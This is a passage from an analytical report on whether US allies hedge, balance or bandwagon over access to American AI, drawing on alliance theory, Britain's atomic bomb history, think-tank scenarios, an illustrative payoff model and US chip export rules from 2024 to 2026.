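An ally can use Haacke and Ciorciari's idea of risk to estimate roughly how much to spend on a fallback. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut-off would cost the ally €10 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is €500 million a year. A fallback that reduced the damage to €4 billion would lower the expected loss to €200 million, so it would be worth up to €300 million a year.

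The fallback may also change the chance of a cut-off. If the United States resented it and the chance rose to 8%, the expected loss would be €320 million and the fallback would be worth €180 million. At 12.5% it would be worth nothing. But Haacke and Ciorciari argue that hedging should make a great power more wary of putting pressure on the hedger. A cut-off that does less damage is also a weaker bargaining tool. If the chance fell to 3%, the expected loss would be €120 million and the fallback would be worth €380 million. An ally that hedges quietly is trying to make a cut-off less likely without causing resentment.

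A government that starts building only after a cut-off will wait years for a replacement. Noetra expects its first major model around the 2028 fiscal year, and the European Union's first large AI data centres will probably not open until about the middle of 2028.

### Is hedging only prudent diplomacy?

David Martin Jones and Nicole Jenne argued in 2021 that "hedging" is a grand name for prudence. In their view, governments adjust to events as they come, with no overall plan. John Hemmings similarly argued in 2017 that what looks like a hedge may be the accidental result of ministries that cannot agree.

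Haacke and Ciorciari reply that if hedging meant only prudence, almost any pragmatic act would count and the term would be useless. That is a good reason to define hedging narrowly, but not evidence that governments plan their hedges. Haacke and Ciorciari also argue that a policy can be strategic even when it comes out of bargaining between departments. This seems right as long as someone compared the risks with the means available.

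Jones and Jenne's objection applies to much of what scholars have called hedging. A president who visits Beijing a month after Washington may just be polite. The objection is weaker for idle computer capacity, which costs money every year and would be a waste if access to American models were certain. The best evidence of a hedge is therefore spending that would make little sense unless the relationship might fail. Researchers still need to code such spending carefully, because a government may simply want to help a local company.

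Hemmings's point is harder to dismiss in AI. A defence ministry might buy American models while a digital ministry subsidises a national one, without either consulting the other. The result would look like a hedge, but if the country lost access to the American models, the defence ministry might find that the national model cannot read its files.

### What hedging theory predicts

Hedging theory predicts that allies will pay for fallbacks while American control of AI is still a risk to them rather than a threat. They would start once they see that the United States could cut them off, even if it has never coerced them. Walt would expect them to wait until the United States acts more threateningly. Hedging theory also predicts that most hedgers will keep buying American AI and that their fallbacks will cover essential services first.

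Allies should stop hedging when the uncertainty ends. If the United States repeatedly uses cut-offs against them, the risk becomes a threat, and they should balance if they can or give in if they have no fallback. They should also spend less on alternatives if a dangerous neighbour makes American protection indispensable. Korolev would expect more allies to face this choice as the rivalry with China intensifies. If Simón and Figiaconi are right, states that neither side can risk losing will be exceptions.

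The theory would be wrong if allies that feared a cut-off signed exclusive American contracts and bought no fallback. It would also be doubtful if spending on national AI depended on how well local companies lobbied and had little to do with how much harm a cut-off would cause.

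## How to tell the three strategies apart in AI policy

To test these predictions, we first have to decide which strategy an ally is following, and one policy can fit all three. For example, a government that builds a national data centre with American chips may be bandwagoning, since it is buying from the leading state and may need that state's permission to replace the chips. It may be hedging if it plans to run an open-weight model there should American companies stop serving it. It may be balancing if the centre is a first step towards an AI industry that doesn't depend on the United States.

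Britain's atomic bomb poses the same puzzle, and historians can now read much of what ministers and officials wrote at the time.

### Britain's bomb and the McMahon Act

In 1943 Britain merged its atomic research with the larger American effort under the Quebec Agreement, and each government promised not to use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Truman later said he had meant only basic science. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with close allies.

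On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. They did so against American wishes and although Britain could not afford it, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), an account on the British government's history blog. The ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. It remained an American ally throughout, and in July 1958 the two countries agreed to resume exchanging nuclear materials, technology and information.

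Britain's pursuit of the bomb can be read as balancing against the United States. In October 1946, an official recalled, ministers were about to reject a uranium plant as too expensive when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late. He said he did not want any later foreign secretary to be talked to as the American secretary of state had just talked to him. A month later the prime minister, Clement Attlee, wrote to Bevin that Britain should not give the Americans "the impression that we cannot get on without them". The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* adds that a British bomb might have helped to restrain the United States in a crisis. Being drawn into an American war was a real worry, because American bombers used British bases. In a parliamentary debate, an MP complained that the British would be the first targets in a war, yet had sent no observers to an American atomic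 explosion since 1947 (Hansard, 1951).

But Attlee's government was also trying to get the United States more involved in defending Europe, which is hard to reconcile with trying to check American power. It wanted to deter the Soviet Union, so its policy is better described as balancing against Moscow than against Washington.

The argument that Britain was bandwagoning rests on what it gave up. In January 1948 it gave up its right of consent over American use of the bomb. Ending that right was a prominent American aim in the negotiations, according to US State Department records. Britain also gave up its equal share of new uranium ore, which had been piling up there while the American programme ran short. After the 1948 agreement the United States consistently got most of the new ore, as the American official Gordon Arneson recorded in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom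 Atomic Energy Relations*. Britain got information in nine agreed areas, though less than it wanted.

Yet Britain refused the offers that a bandwagoning state would be most likely to accept. General Dwight Eisenhower proposed that Britain give up its programme in return for a number of American bombs, according to a British military record of February 1949 that The Independent later reported. That December, American officials suggested moving key British scientists into the American programme. They admitted that this would "necessarily curtail" British weapons work, according to *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee*, in which Arneson forwarded their remarks to his British counterpart. The British replied that a first-class power should not depend on others for such weapons. They offered instead to limit their programme in exchange for American bombs, but American opposition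 and the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 ended the talks.

That counter-offer is the best evidence for hedging. Britain was willing to scale back its own programme if it had American bombs, but not to give it up. Attlee later explained that NATO did not yet exist and the United States might have become isolationist again. His memoir appeared in 1961, when he knew how things had turned out, but Britain's behaviour after 1958 supports his account. It bought an American submarine reactor and later American missiles, but kept making its own warheads.

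The record therefore points to hedging against the United States combined with balancing against the Soviet Union, though not cleanly. Ministers had approved a plutonium plant in December 1945, eight months before the McMahon Act, so the cut-off cannot be the whole explanation. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, called the decision to build a bomb "fundamental and almost instinctive". In his *Introduction* to a collection of Cabinet papers, Michael Quinlan finds several motives, including prestige and influence in Washington. He finds almost no trace of what he calls straight Gaullism, the belief that a great nation should not ultimately trust its safety to anyone else.

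The bomb may also have helped Britain regain access. Quinlan, once the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, links the change in 1958 to British tests that had demonstrated technical competence. But the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik five weeks before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test, and the shock made Americans keener to pool scientific work with allies. We can't tell from this case whether the tests or Sputnik mattered more.

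### Five questions about an AI policy

An analyst who wants to classify an AI policy can ask much the same things that separate the readings of Britain's bomb.

**Who could switch the system off?** The answer depends on the time frame. Britain could fire its American-made missiles without American permission, but would have struggled to maintain them for decades without American help. Similarly, a data centre running a downloaded model might work normally the day after a cut-off but be badly outdated three years later. A supplier can also do harm without cutting anything off. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* suggests that a country seeking economic dominance would rarely stop supply outright, and would instead manipulate it subtly, as major oil suppliers have. The analyst should therefore ask who could delay the next chips or hold back the newest model,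 as well as who could cut off supply.

**What did the ally concede to the leader?** A concession reveals more about the ally's strategy if the ally gives up something important and can't easily get it back. Britain made such a concession when it gave up its veto over American use of the atomic bomb. A joint statement about trustworthy AI reveals less because it requires little sacrifice and is easy to reverse.

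**Does the policy keep a second supplier?** Britain's second supplier was its own weapons programme. Britain also considered working with France in the 1960s and 1970s, but Quinlan notes that cooperating with the United States limited what it could do with the French. An ally can lose alternatives this way without signing an exclusive contract.

**Does the policy lower the leader's power, or only the ally's exposure to it?** Britain's nuclear weapons limited the damage it would suffer if the United States withdrew, but did not reduce the American arsenal.

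**What would the ally do if access were guaranteed?** This question is the hardest to answer because no government can guarantee access forever. The closest evidence is how an ally responds to a better offer, such as those Britain received in 1949 and 1958.

| Question | Balancing against the leader | Hedging | Bandwagoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could switch the system off? | Only the ally or its partners | The leader could stop the main system but not the fallback | The leader or its companies |
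| What did the ally concede? | Little, even at the cost of annoying the leader | Enough to keep access, but nothing that rules out the fallback | Something costly and hard to reverse |
| Is there a second supplier? | Yes, and the ally moves its main business there | Yes, in reserve | No, or the ally gives one up |
| Leader's power or ally's exposure? | Lowers the leader's power | Lowers only the ally's exposure | Lowers neither and may raise both |
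| What if access were guaranteed? | Carry on building | Cut back the fallback | Take the access and stop making concessions for it |

Leash-slipping, like hedging, lowers only the ally's exposure, but a leash-slipping ally would keep building its own system even if it had guaranteed access. Quinlan notes that France, the usual example, almost always bore a nuclear burden several times Britain's. A government that only wants to create jobs would also keep building, but it would have little reason to check whether the system could survive a cut-off.

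The questions can distinguish three versions of the national data centre. The ally is bandwagoning if an American company runs the centre, the ally has promised to buy nothing from China, and its ministries have no other system. It is hedging if its own engineers run the centre and twice a year practise moving the tax office from an American model to an open-weight one. Balancing is harder with American chips. The ally might use them to train models that it gives to other governments, to reduce American leverage over all of them, but it would still need a way to replace the chips.

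The answers will be mixed for most real policies, so the analyst should decide beforehand which ones count most. A reasonable rule is that a policy is hedging rather than bandwagoning if a usable second supplier exists, and balancing rather than hedging if it reduces the leader's power. The analyst should also name the state at which the policy is aimed. Without a named target, Britain's policy in 1947 can only be classed as both balancing and hedging, which is true but doesn't show which strategy applied to which state.

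### Chatham House's four paths

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, sets out four options for countries that cannot match the United States or China: specialising, aligning, sharing sovereignty and hedging. These options describe what a government might buy or build, and only partly match the three strategies.

A country specialises by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML's lithography machines. The United States could still switch off the country's AI, but the country would have something to withhold in return. The label depends on how the country uses that leverage. Withholding machines to force a change in American policy would be balancing. Chatham House instead recommends trading specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing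 power, which could be bandwagoning for profit if the country kept no fallback. Such a trade can go badly, as it did when Britain gave up most of a scarce material, uranium, and got limited information back. A country can also lose a speciality by selling it. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now counts this as a major strategic loss for Britain.

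Aligning means committing fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for access, security and lower costs. Chatham House's example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project. An American ally that aligns with the United States is bandwagoning, and Chatham House says that "Alignment is not a hedge". But it also advises aligned countries to keep enough technical skill to leave if the terms get worse. A country that took this advice seriously enough to have a second system ready would count as a hedger. An American ally that aligned with China instead would be changing sides.

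Sharing sovereignty looks most like external balancing, because several countries pool money, research and rules. The European Union is the most developed example, with joint supercomputers, shared research programmes and a common AI law. Yet Chatham House values sharing mainly as a defence because it makes any one member harder to isolate or coerce, which lowers the members' exposure. Collective bargaining with American companies goes further and may reduce American power, which would make it soft balancing. Members that fill a shared data centre with American chips and run only American models on it share little more than the cost.

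The path called hedging does not always meet the definition of hedging. Chatham House describes a country that combines several foreign providers with national systems in critical areas, and gives Japan and Singapore as examples. Buying from several providers is only diversification, which Haacke and Ciorciari do not count as hedging, and it protects a country even less if all the providers are American. Foreign open-weight models are safer than foreign proprietary ones, though Chatham House cautions that they may still create dependence. Its proposals to reserve funding and negotiate alternative partnerships in advance come much closer to hedging. Chatham House also thinks the hedging path suits countries that face no immediate existential threat pushing them towards alignment. Japan is a slightly strange example, because China and North Korea are nearby.

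### Can realists relabel any behaviour?

Walt, Schweller and Waltz are realists, who explain international politics mainly through power and the lack of any authority above states. Critics say realists can fit almost any behaviour into their theories once they know what happened.

John Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, borrows the philosopher Imre Lakatos's test for judging how scientists revise a theory when evidence goes against it. Revisions are progressive if they lead to new discoveries and degenerating if they only protect the theory from failure. Vasquez judges realist work on balancing to be degenerating. He objects that its theories keep changing, that realists will not say which version would refute the whole approach if it proved false, that they keep adding propositions to explain away flaws, and that they have produced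 few strong findings.

An analyst could find a theory to fit whatever allies do about AI. If they resist the United States, the analyst can cite Waltz. If they join it, the analyst can cite Walt and say they felt more threatened by China, or cite Schweller and say they wanted chips. If they do some of each, the analyst can call it hedging.

In *The Progressive Power of Realism*, Walt (1997) replies that historians and philosophers of science have largely abandoned Lakatos's model, and that Vasquez mistakes disagreement among realists for decay. The second point is fair. Walt and Schweller contradict each other about how states behave, so evidence can support one and count against the other. But this defense works only if each says in advance what evidence would count against his theory.

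In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik (1999) accept that many realist theories are testable, but object that realists now rely on causes other than power, such as beliefs and domestic politics, and still call the result realism. They ask how anyone could tell whether Western Europe's Cold War alliance with the much stronger United States supports Walt's theory, when Walt does not specify how much weight intentions carry relative to power. They also argue that Schweller makes states' goals more important than power but has no consistent theory of where those goals come from. Without one, an analyst could treat an AI deal as evidence that an ally is one of Schweller's "jackals", then use that label to explain the deal.

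Schweller and Wohlforth were among five scholars who replied in *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?* (2000). The missing weights and the circular reasoning matter far more for judging allies' AI policies than whether Schweller's and Wohlforth's theories count as "realist".

The five questions help avoid the circular reasoning because an analyst can record who controls a data centre, what the ally conceded and whether it has a second supplier without knowing which theory the answers will support. Two analysts can also answer the questions separately and compare results. If they agree that an ally gave up its only alternative to American AI, a later decline in relations with Washington would not be a reason to call the policy a hedge.

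Motives are still hard to establish. The British evidence includes secret messages and military records that outsiders could not read for decades, and even these are open to dispute. For AI agreements signed since 2024, analysts have mostly press releases, budgets and leaks. They should treat any answer about what an ally would do with guaranteed access as a guess, and not let it override answers based on what they can observe.

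The questions also cannot supply the weights missing from Walt's theory. Two analysts could agree that an ally is hedging but disagree about why. One could say that the ally saw only a risk, as hedging theory expects, and the other that American threats were too unclear for it to balance, as Walt would expect. To choose between these explanations, they would need a record of the ally's situation from before it acted.

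## The conditions that favour each strategy

A record of an ally's situation before it acts should cover seven conditions: the size and durability of the American lead, the frontier premium, the probability of a cut-off, the ally's own chokepoints, whether it has a usable second supplier, whether it shares a rival with the United States, and how capable its government is. Walt, Schweller and hedging theorists often predict the same behaviour for different reasons, so their theories can be tested against each other only under conditions where their predictions differ.

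### The lead and the frontier premium

Suppose the American lead widens while American conduct towards allies stays the same. Waltz would expect allies to spend more on independence. Walt would expect little change, or less resistance if the lead became very large. Schweller would expect more allies to join the United States, because it would look more like the winner. Hedging theorists care less about the size of the lead than about whether anyone can tell how long it will last.

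Nobody can tell yet whether followers will be able to catch up with the leader. RAND, an American research institute, modelled competing blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap grows until no change of policy would let the followers catch up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most of AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership as a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to influence how AI spreads. Open-weight models have so far stayed within months of the frontier, which fits the Stanford view better, though much of that record comes from a time when people still did most of the research.

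An ally that is unsure about the lead may wait. In *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, Savic and Shirkey use game theory to argue that a state balances against a rising power only if acting now looks less burdensome or more effective than acting later. They also find that potential balancers have more trouble with uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities than about its intentions, and that states are more likely to delay than to leave the balancing to another state. Their work concerns military balancing, and their main historical cases are from Europe in the 1930s. Still, the best AI models are often unreleased, so allies know even less about the leader's capabilities than they would with tanks. An ally that does nothing about AI may be waiting to learn more, so an analyst should not assume that it is content.

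A large frontier premium makes American AI a better reward for siding with the United States, so Schweller would expect more allies to do so. It also makes a cut-off more damaging, so Walt would expect an ally that distrusts the United States to try harder to reduce its dependence. A hedger needs a fallback more when the premium is large, but the available fallbacks are worse.

The size of the premium depends on the task. In September 2026 Mozilla found that open and closed models could both do jobs that take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models could do jobs that take eight to twelve hours. Two ministries in the same government could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the country needs frontier access.

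### The probability of a cut-off

Leicht's *Cut Off* gives three reasons to expect frontier access to become scarcer. The first is security. Developers hold back models that could help attackers, and they want to stop competitors from training cheap copies on a model's answers (distillation). The second is a shortage of computing power. Unlike ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, a frontier model uses chips that someone else wanted, and American firms may ask to be served first. The third is politics, because officials who control access for security reasons may later use that control to win a trade dispute.

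These reasons provide an unusually good test of the theories. If an ally loses access because American companies have run out of chips, it has no new evidence of hostile intent, so Walt would not expect it to balance. A hedging theorist would still expect it to pay for a fallback, since a hospital without a working model faces the same problems whatever the cause. Schweller would expect allies to find the American offer less attractive, and those that still accepted it to ask for their chips early.

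An ally may lose only some of its access. Leicht expects new models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted firms, then to customers that pass strict checks. Most other users would get restricted products, with full access only when the next generation was already on its way. An ally near the back of this queue would never be cut off, but it would always be using older AI than those ahead of it.

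### Chokepoints and second suppliers

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the theory of weaponized interdependence in 2019. As TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* explains, they argued that globalisation had sent most cross-border activity through a few hubs. Whoever controls a hub can observe what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. A reserve model protects an ally only against being shut out. The ally's everyday work still passes through American servers, where the United States may be able to observe it.

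Some allies control chokepoints of their own. Winter-Levy thinks these positions are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI endangers middle powers most. Leicht adds that an ally's factories can also give it leverage. If AI multiplies industrial output, a United States in a close race with China would gain a great deal from having German and Japanese industry on its side. He advises allies to negotiate early because the terms they can get will worsen as AI becomes more important.

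Others doubt that allies should bargain this way. Brookings warns that using chokepoints to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that allies want to avoid. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the idea that Europe should pay almost any price for frontier models, and thinks it dangerous to suggest that Europe can thrive by integrating them into its factories. One practical reason to share her worry is that a manufacturer's operating data is valuable partly because nobody else has it. An ally that trades this data for access may therefore have little to offer at the next negotiation.

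The demands an ally makes when bargaining over its chokepoint help to tell the theories apart. Walt would expect a threatened ally to demand that the United States stop coercing it. Schweller would expect an ambitious ally to demand more chips or a larger share of the profits. A hedger would ask for guaranteed access, and might spend less on a fallback if it believed the guarantee.

Running a second supplier's models may become more expensive, even if the models are free. Leicht points out that newer models often get better results by using more computing power each time they run. Free models may also become scarce. In AI Frontiers, he suggests that if powerful models caused enough harm, even China might have to publish fewer of them.

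All three theories are consistent with an ally buying from a second supplier, but they differ on when it would move its main business there. Walt would expect the move after American coercion. Schweller would expect the ally to follow the better offer, with or without coercion. A hedger would keep using both suppliers, even if one was rather worse.

### Shared rivals and capable governments

Walt's and Schweller's theories are hard to tell apart when an ally and the leading state share a rival. Both predict that Japan would stay close to the United States, Walt's because China is nearby and dangerous, and Schweller's because Japan is fairly satisfied with the existing order or hopes to gain from a growing American lead. The terms an ally accepts distinguish the theories better, because an ally that needs protection from China is likely to accept a poor AI agreement to keep that protection,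 while one that joined for profit is likely to refuse.

Hedging theorists disagree about whether smaller states can keep hedging during intense great-power rivalry. Korolev expects such rivalry to force them to choose. Kuik, in *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, accepts that neutrality is becoming harder to maintain but thinks Malaysia can still hedge, because the great powers are at peace, a state can offset its policy in one sector with its policy in another, and it can deal actively with many partners. His argument may not apply as well to AI, because a single American export rule can cover chips, models and cloud services, leaving an ally with fewer sectors in which to offset its policies.

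The seventh condition is whether a government can pay for its preferred strategy and carry it out. Leicht once advised middle powers not to enter a race they could not win, but he now favours a joint frontier model. Reed reports his estimate that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is less than a fifth of what five American companies are likely to invest in 2026. Brookings estimates that even a narrower effort in robots and industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide tens of billions. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI may widen the gap between middle powers and great powers just as many middle powers hope to become more independent.

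Walt expects the weakest states to bandwagon. Schweller gives more weight to a government's aims than to its capabilities, so he would expect two equally capable allies to behave differently if only one was ambitious. In Kuik's theory, domestic politics mainly affects how a state hedges.

### Where the theories disagree

| Condition | Walt | Schweller | Hedging theory | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
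| Wider American lead, same American conduct | Little change, or less resistance if the lead is very large | More allies join | Allies hedge while they cannot tell if it will last | New AI deals and spending on independence soon afterwards |
| Large frontier premium | Distrustful allies try to reduce their dependence | More allies join | More need for a fallback, but a worse one | Whether allies that the United States has treated well sign or build |
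| Likelier cut-off | Balancing if the cause is coercion | Joining becomes less attractive | Fallbacks, whatever the cause | The response to a shortage without coercion |
| Ally controls a chokepoint | Uses it to resist coercion | Sells it for a larger share | Trades it for secure access | What the ally asks for |
| Usable second supplier | Ally moves its main business after coercion | Ally takes the better offer | Ally keeps both | The response to a better offer from the second supplier |
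| Shared rival | Ally stays close, even on poor terms | Ally stays while it gains or likes the existing order | Less hedging once the rival is a clear threat | Whether the ally accepts poor terms |
| Capable government | Balances if threatened | Depends on what it wants | Chooses a different kind of hedge | Whether equally capable allies differ with their ambitions |

A shortage is the cleanest test because it changes the ally's access without changing how the United States treats the ally. Most real events change several conditions at once. A new American model, for instance, can widen the lead, raise the premium and give officials a reason to restrict exports.

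### Carnegie's four scenarios

In an October 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Winter-Levy sets out four scenarios by combining the frontier premium with the speed of AI progress.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, and American export controls help preserve a lead in chips. The United States then has the ability and the incentive to keep its best models to itself, and allies may have to lobby for their government agencies to get access before the public does. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to find a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. Because fallbacks would be poor and a joint rival model would be enormously expensive, many allies would probably join and keep whatever leverage they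 had. They would also suffer more in this world than in any other if the United States broke its promises.

The names of the other three scenarios fit the remaining combinations. "Transform or Die" suits fast progress with cheap alternatives close behind. A cut-off would then do less harm, and the main danger would be reorganising the economy too slowly. Any ally with enough chips to run an open-weight model would do well to hedge.

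In the "Tiered Access" scenario, progress is slow and the premium is large. The United States could ration its best models for years, but a model built by several allies would also stay useful for years, so they could renew their agreement less often. External balancing looks more practical here than in any other scenario. In "Adopt for Advantage", where progress is slow and the premium is small, an ally could buy from the cheapest supplier and would gain little from either loyalty or independence.

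Fast progress with a small premium may not last. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, illustrates why with a bicycle race. When the leader starts downhill, a 30-second gap stays 30 seconds, but the distance between the riders grows. In Mozilla's figures, open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore manage tasks roughly 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If the doubling time fell to 2.2 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 2², or 4. An ally could thus move from Transform or Die to Chokepoint World even if its open-weight supplier's lag did not grow. However, open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, so the lag may shrink instead.

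A small premium doesn't guarantee independence either. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, bases a different set of four scenarios on whether AI models become interchangeable and how much capital a company needs to compete. In his "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only huge companies can afford to produce them. No single model would be worth much more than another, yet an ally might still have to buy from a few American firms that answer to the same government. His "Specialized Frontiers" scenario is better for middle powers because the best model differs by field, so an ally could own one of the leading models.

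Winter-Levy recommends that governments unsure which scenario is coming should keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst cases. But a government that waits for certainty may act too late. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could have known how much they would matter to AI.

### Is the race military or commercial?

An ally's access also depends on what the United States thinks the goal of the AI race is. Leicht argued in July 2025 that American officials had not settled this, and he described three views.

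On the military view, AI is mainly a weapon, so the United States should guard its best models and share them only with a trusted circle. An ally would have to choose a patron and prove itself indispensable and safe, for example by securing its data centres and enforcing American export controls. On the commercial view, the United States wins by selling AI to as many countries as possible. An ally would need little more than money, and might also do business with China. On the third view, access to AI is a way to build a sphere of influence, so the United States would offer exclusive deals in return for resources, factories or a promise to exclude Chinese suppliers.

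Hedging is easiest in a commercial race, since a company that wants market share has little reason to punish a customer for keeping a backup model. In a military race, the leader may see a Chinese model on a ministry's servers as a security risk, and under an exclusive deal, using that model may break the contract. A backup that was harmless one year could therefore provoke the leader the next, even if the ally has changed nothing.

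Allies would have the hardest choice if the two leading states disagreed about sharing their models. Leicht imagines the United States guarding its models while China, unable to catch up, offers cheap ones to everyone. An ally could make major political concessions to get the American models or accept the cheaper, slightly worse Chinese ones. If it chose the Chinese models and the American ones later proved essential to its security, it might not be able to switch.

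American restrictions on AI models complicate any test of Walt's theory, because allies can lose access even when the United States is acting out of fear of China and bears them no ill will. An analyst should therefore compare allies that faced the same American policy at the same time. Otherwise, the analyst could mistake a change in American policy for a change in how allies respond to threats.

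### A model with invented numbers

Suppose an ally has to choose one strategy for the next ten years. Let q be the probability that the United States cuts it off at some point during that time. On a scale where 100 means full access with no spending on alternatives, the strategies might pay:

Joining = 100 − 80q

Hedging = 88 − 30q

Balancing = 60

An ally that bandwagons gets a payoff of 100 if it keeps its access to American AI, but only 20 if it loses it. A hedger spends 12 on a fallback, so it gets 88 if it keeps access and 58 if it loses it. An ally that balances gets 60 in either case, because it no longer relies on American AI.

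Hedging beats joining when 88 − 30q is greater than 100 − 80q, which means q is above 12/50, or 0.24. Balancing beats hedging when q is above 28/30, or about 0.93. If the risk is the same every year, a 0.24 probability of a cut-off over ten years is about 2.7% a year, so an ally could think a cut-off very unlikely in any particular year and still be right to hedge. Balancing is the best choice only if the ally expects a risk above roughly 24% a year.

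Suppose the fallback is worse and leaves the ally with 30 after a cut-off instead of 58. Hedging then pays 88 − 58q. It doesn't overtake joining until q reaches about 0.55, and by then balancing is better than either. So the ally joins when q is below 0.5, balances when it is above, and never hedges. A small increase in its fears, from 0.49 to 0.51, would turn it from a loyal customer into a builder of independent systems. The real explanation would be that the ally had never had a decent fallback, though observers might look for a dramatic cause, such as an insult or a change of government.

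If the value of balancing also falls to 40, hedging is again the best choice between about 0.55 and 0.83, because a poor fallback can still be worth having when independence is even worse.

| Version | Joining is best | Hedging is best | Balancing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fallback, balancing pays 60 | q below 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.93 | q above 0.93 |
| Poor fallback, balancing pays 60 | q below 0.5 | Never | q above 0.5 |
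| Poor fallback, balancing pays 40 | q below about 0.55 | About 0.55 to 0.83 | q above about 0.83 |

Two allies that fear the United States equally may therefore behave differently. If q were 0.4, an ally with a good fallback would hedge and one with a poor fallback would join. An analyst who had not checked the fallbacks might wrongly conclude that the second ally trusted the United States more. The frontier premium also matters. If a joining ally lost only 10 points instead of 80 when it lost access, joining would leave it with at least 90 points however large q was, and a fallback that used up 12 points would never be worthwhile.

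The model's biggest omission is the effect of the ally's own choices on q, since a fallback can provoke a cut-off or make the threat of one less useful. Brookings expects the United States to react to an independent joint effort by middle powers, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening cloud contracts or using security ties to discourage members. With the original pay-offs and q at 0.4, hedging is worth 76 and joining 68, but if hedging pushed q above 0.67, joining would be better.

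How strongly great powers react to weaker states' choices is an open question. Quah (2026), in *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy*, challenges the view that they ignore those choices. He also thinks that aligning, balancing and hedging are too narrow a set of options, because states often respond to American economic pressure with policies that would make sense whatever the great powers did. He sorts responses into acquiescence, adaptation, aggregation (joining with others) and resistance. Acquiescence and resistance take effect immediately, while adaptation and aggregation take time to build, so a state can acquiesce now to gain time for the slower two. The model leaves this out because the ally chooses only once. A real ally could join for three years, quietly build a fallback and then decide whether it still needed to be as accommodating.

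The pay-off for balancing covers only AI. If an ally with a dangerous neighbour balances, it might also lose American military protection, which could make balancing worth far less than 40.

The model also assumes that the ally cares only about the average result. Because each pay-off is linear in q, an ally that thought q was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7 would choose as if it were 0.4. A government that dreaded the worst outcome might hedge at a much lower probability, and one facing an election next year might not hedge at all.

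## What the United States offered and withheld, 2024–2026

At the start of 2024 most American allies could buy as many AI chips as they could pay for. But since October 2023 American companies had needed a licence to send advanced chips to more than 40 countries, including all six Gulf monarchies, because the Commerce Department feared that buyers there would pass them on to China. Over the next three years the US government announced quotas for most of the world, dropped them, began to promote AI exports, and then barred all foreigners from two American models for 18 days.

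### From quotas to export packages

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the diffusion rule. It divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Who was in it | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No national limit |
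| Second | Most other countries, including India, the Gulf states, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

Commerce measured the quota in computing power, so a country that bought newer and faster chips would have reached it sooner. Small orders would not have counted toward it. A government that aligned its export controls with American ones could have roughly doubled its quota. The big American cloud companies could have built more than the quota allowed, but could not have put more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one second-tier country.

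A defence treaty with the United States did not guarantee a place in the first tier. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in the second tier, including Poland and the Baltic states. Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, was in the first. The rule also put ten European Union members in the first tier and 17 in the second.

The United States also planned, for the first time, to control exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, though foreigners could still have used those models over the internet.

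The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes Commerce as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. India and Poland could therefore buy chips freely again, but the Gulf states still needed licences because the 2023 requirement stayed in force.

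On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export American AI in complete packages. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and name the countries they wanted to sell to. The government could then back the packages it chose with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The order's stated aims were to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

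For allies in the second tier, this offer was much better than a quota, but accepting it meant depending on American suppliers for every layer at once. The companies still had to obey export controls, and the order did not guarantee buyers continued access.

### Pax Silica and the rule on Chinese customers

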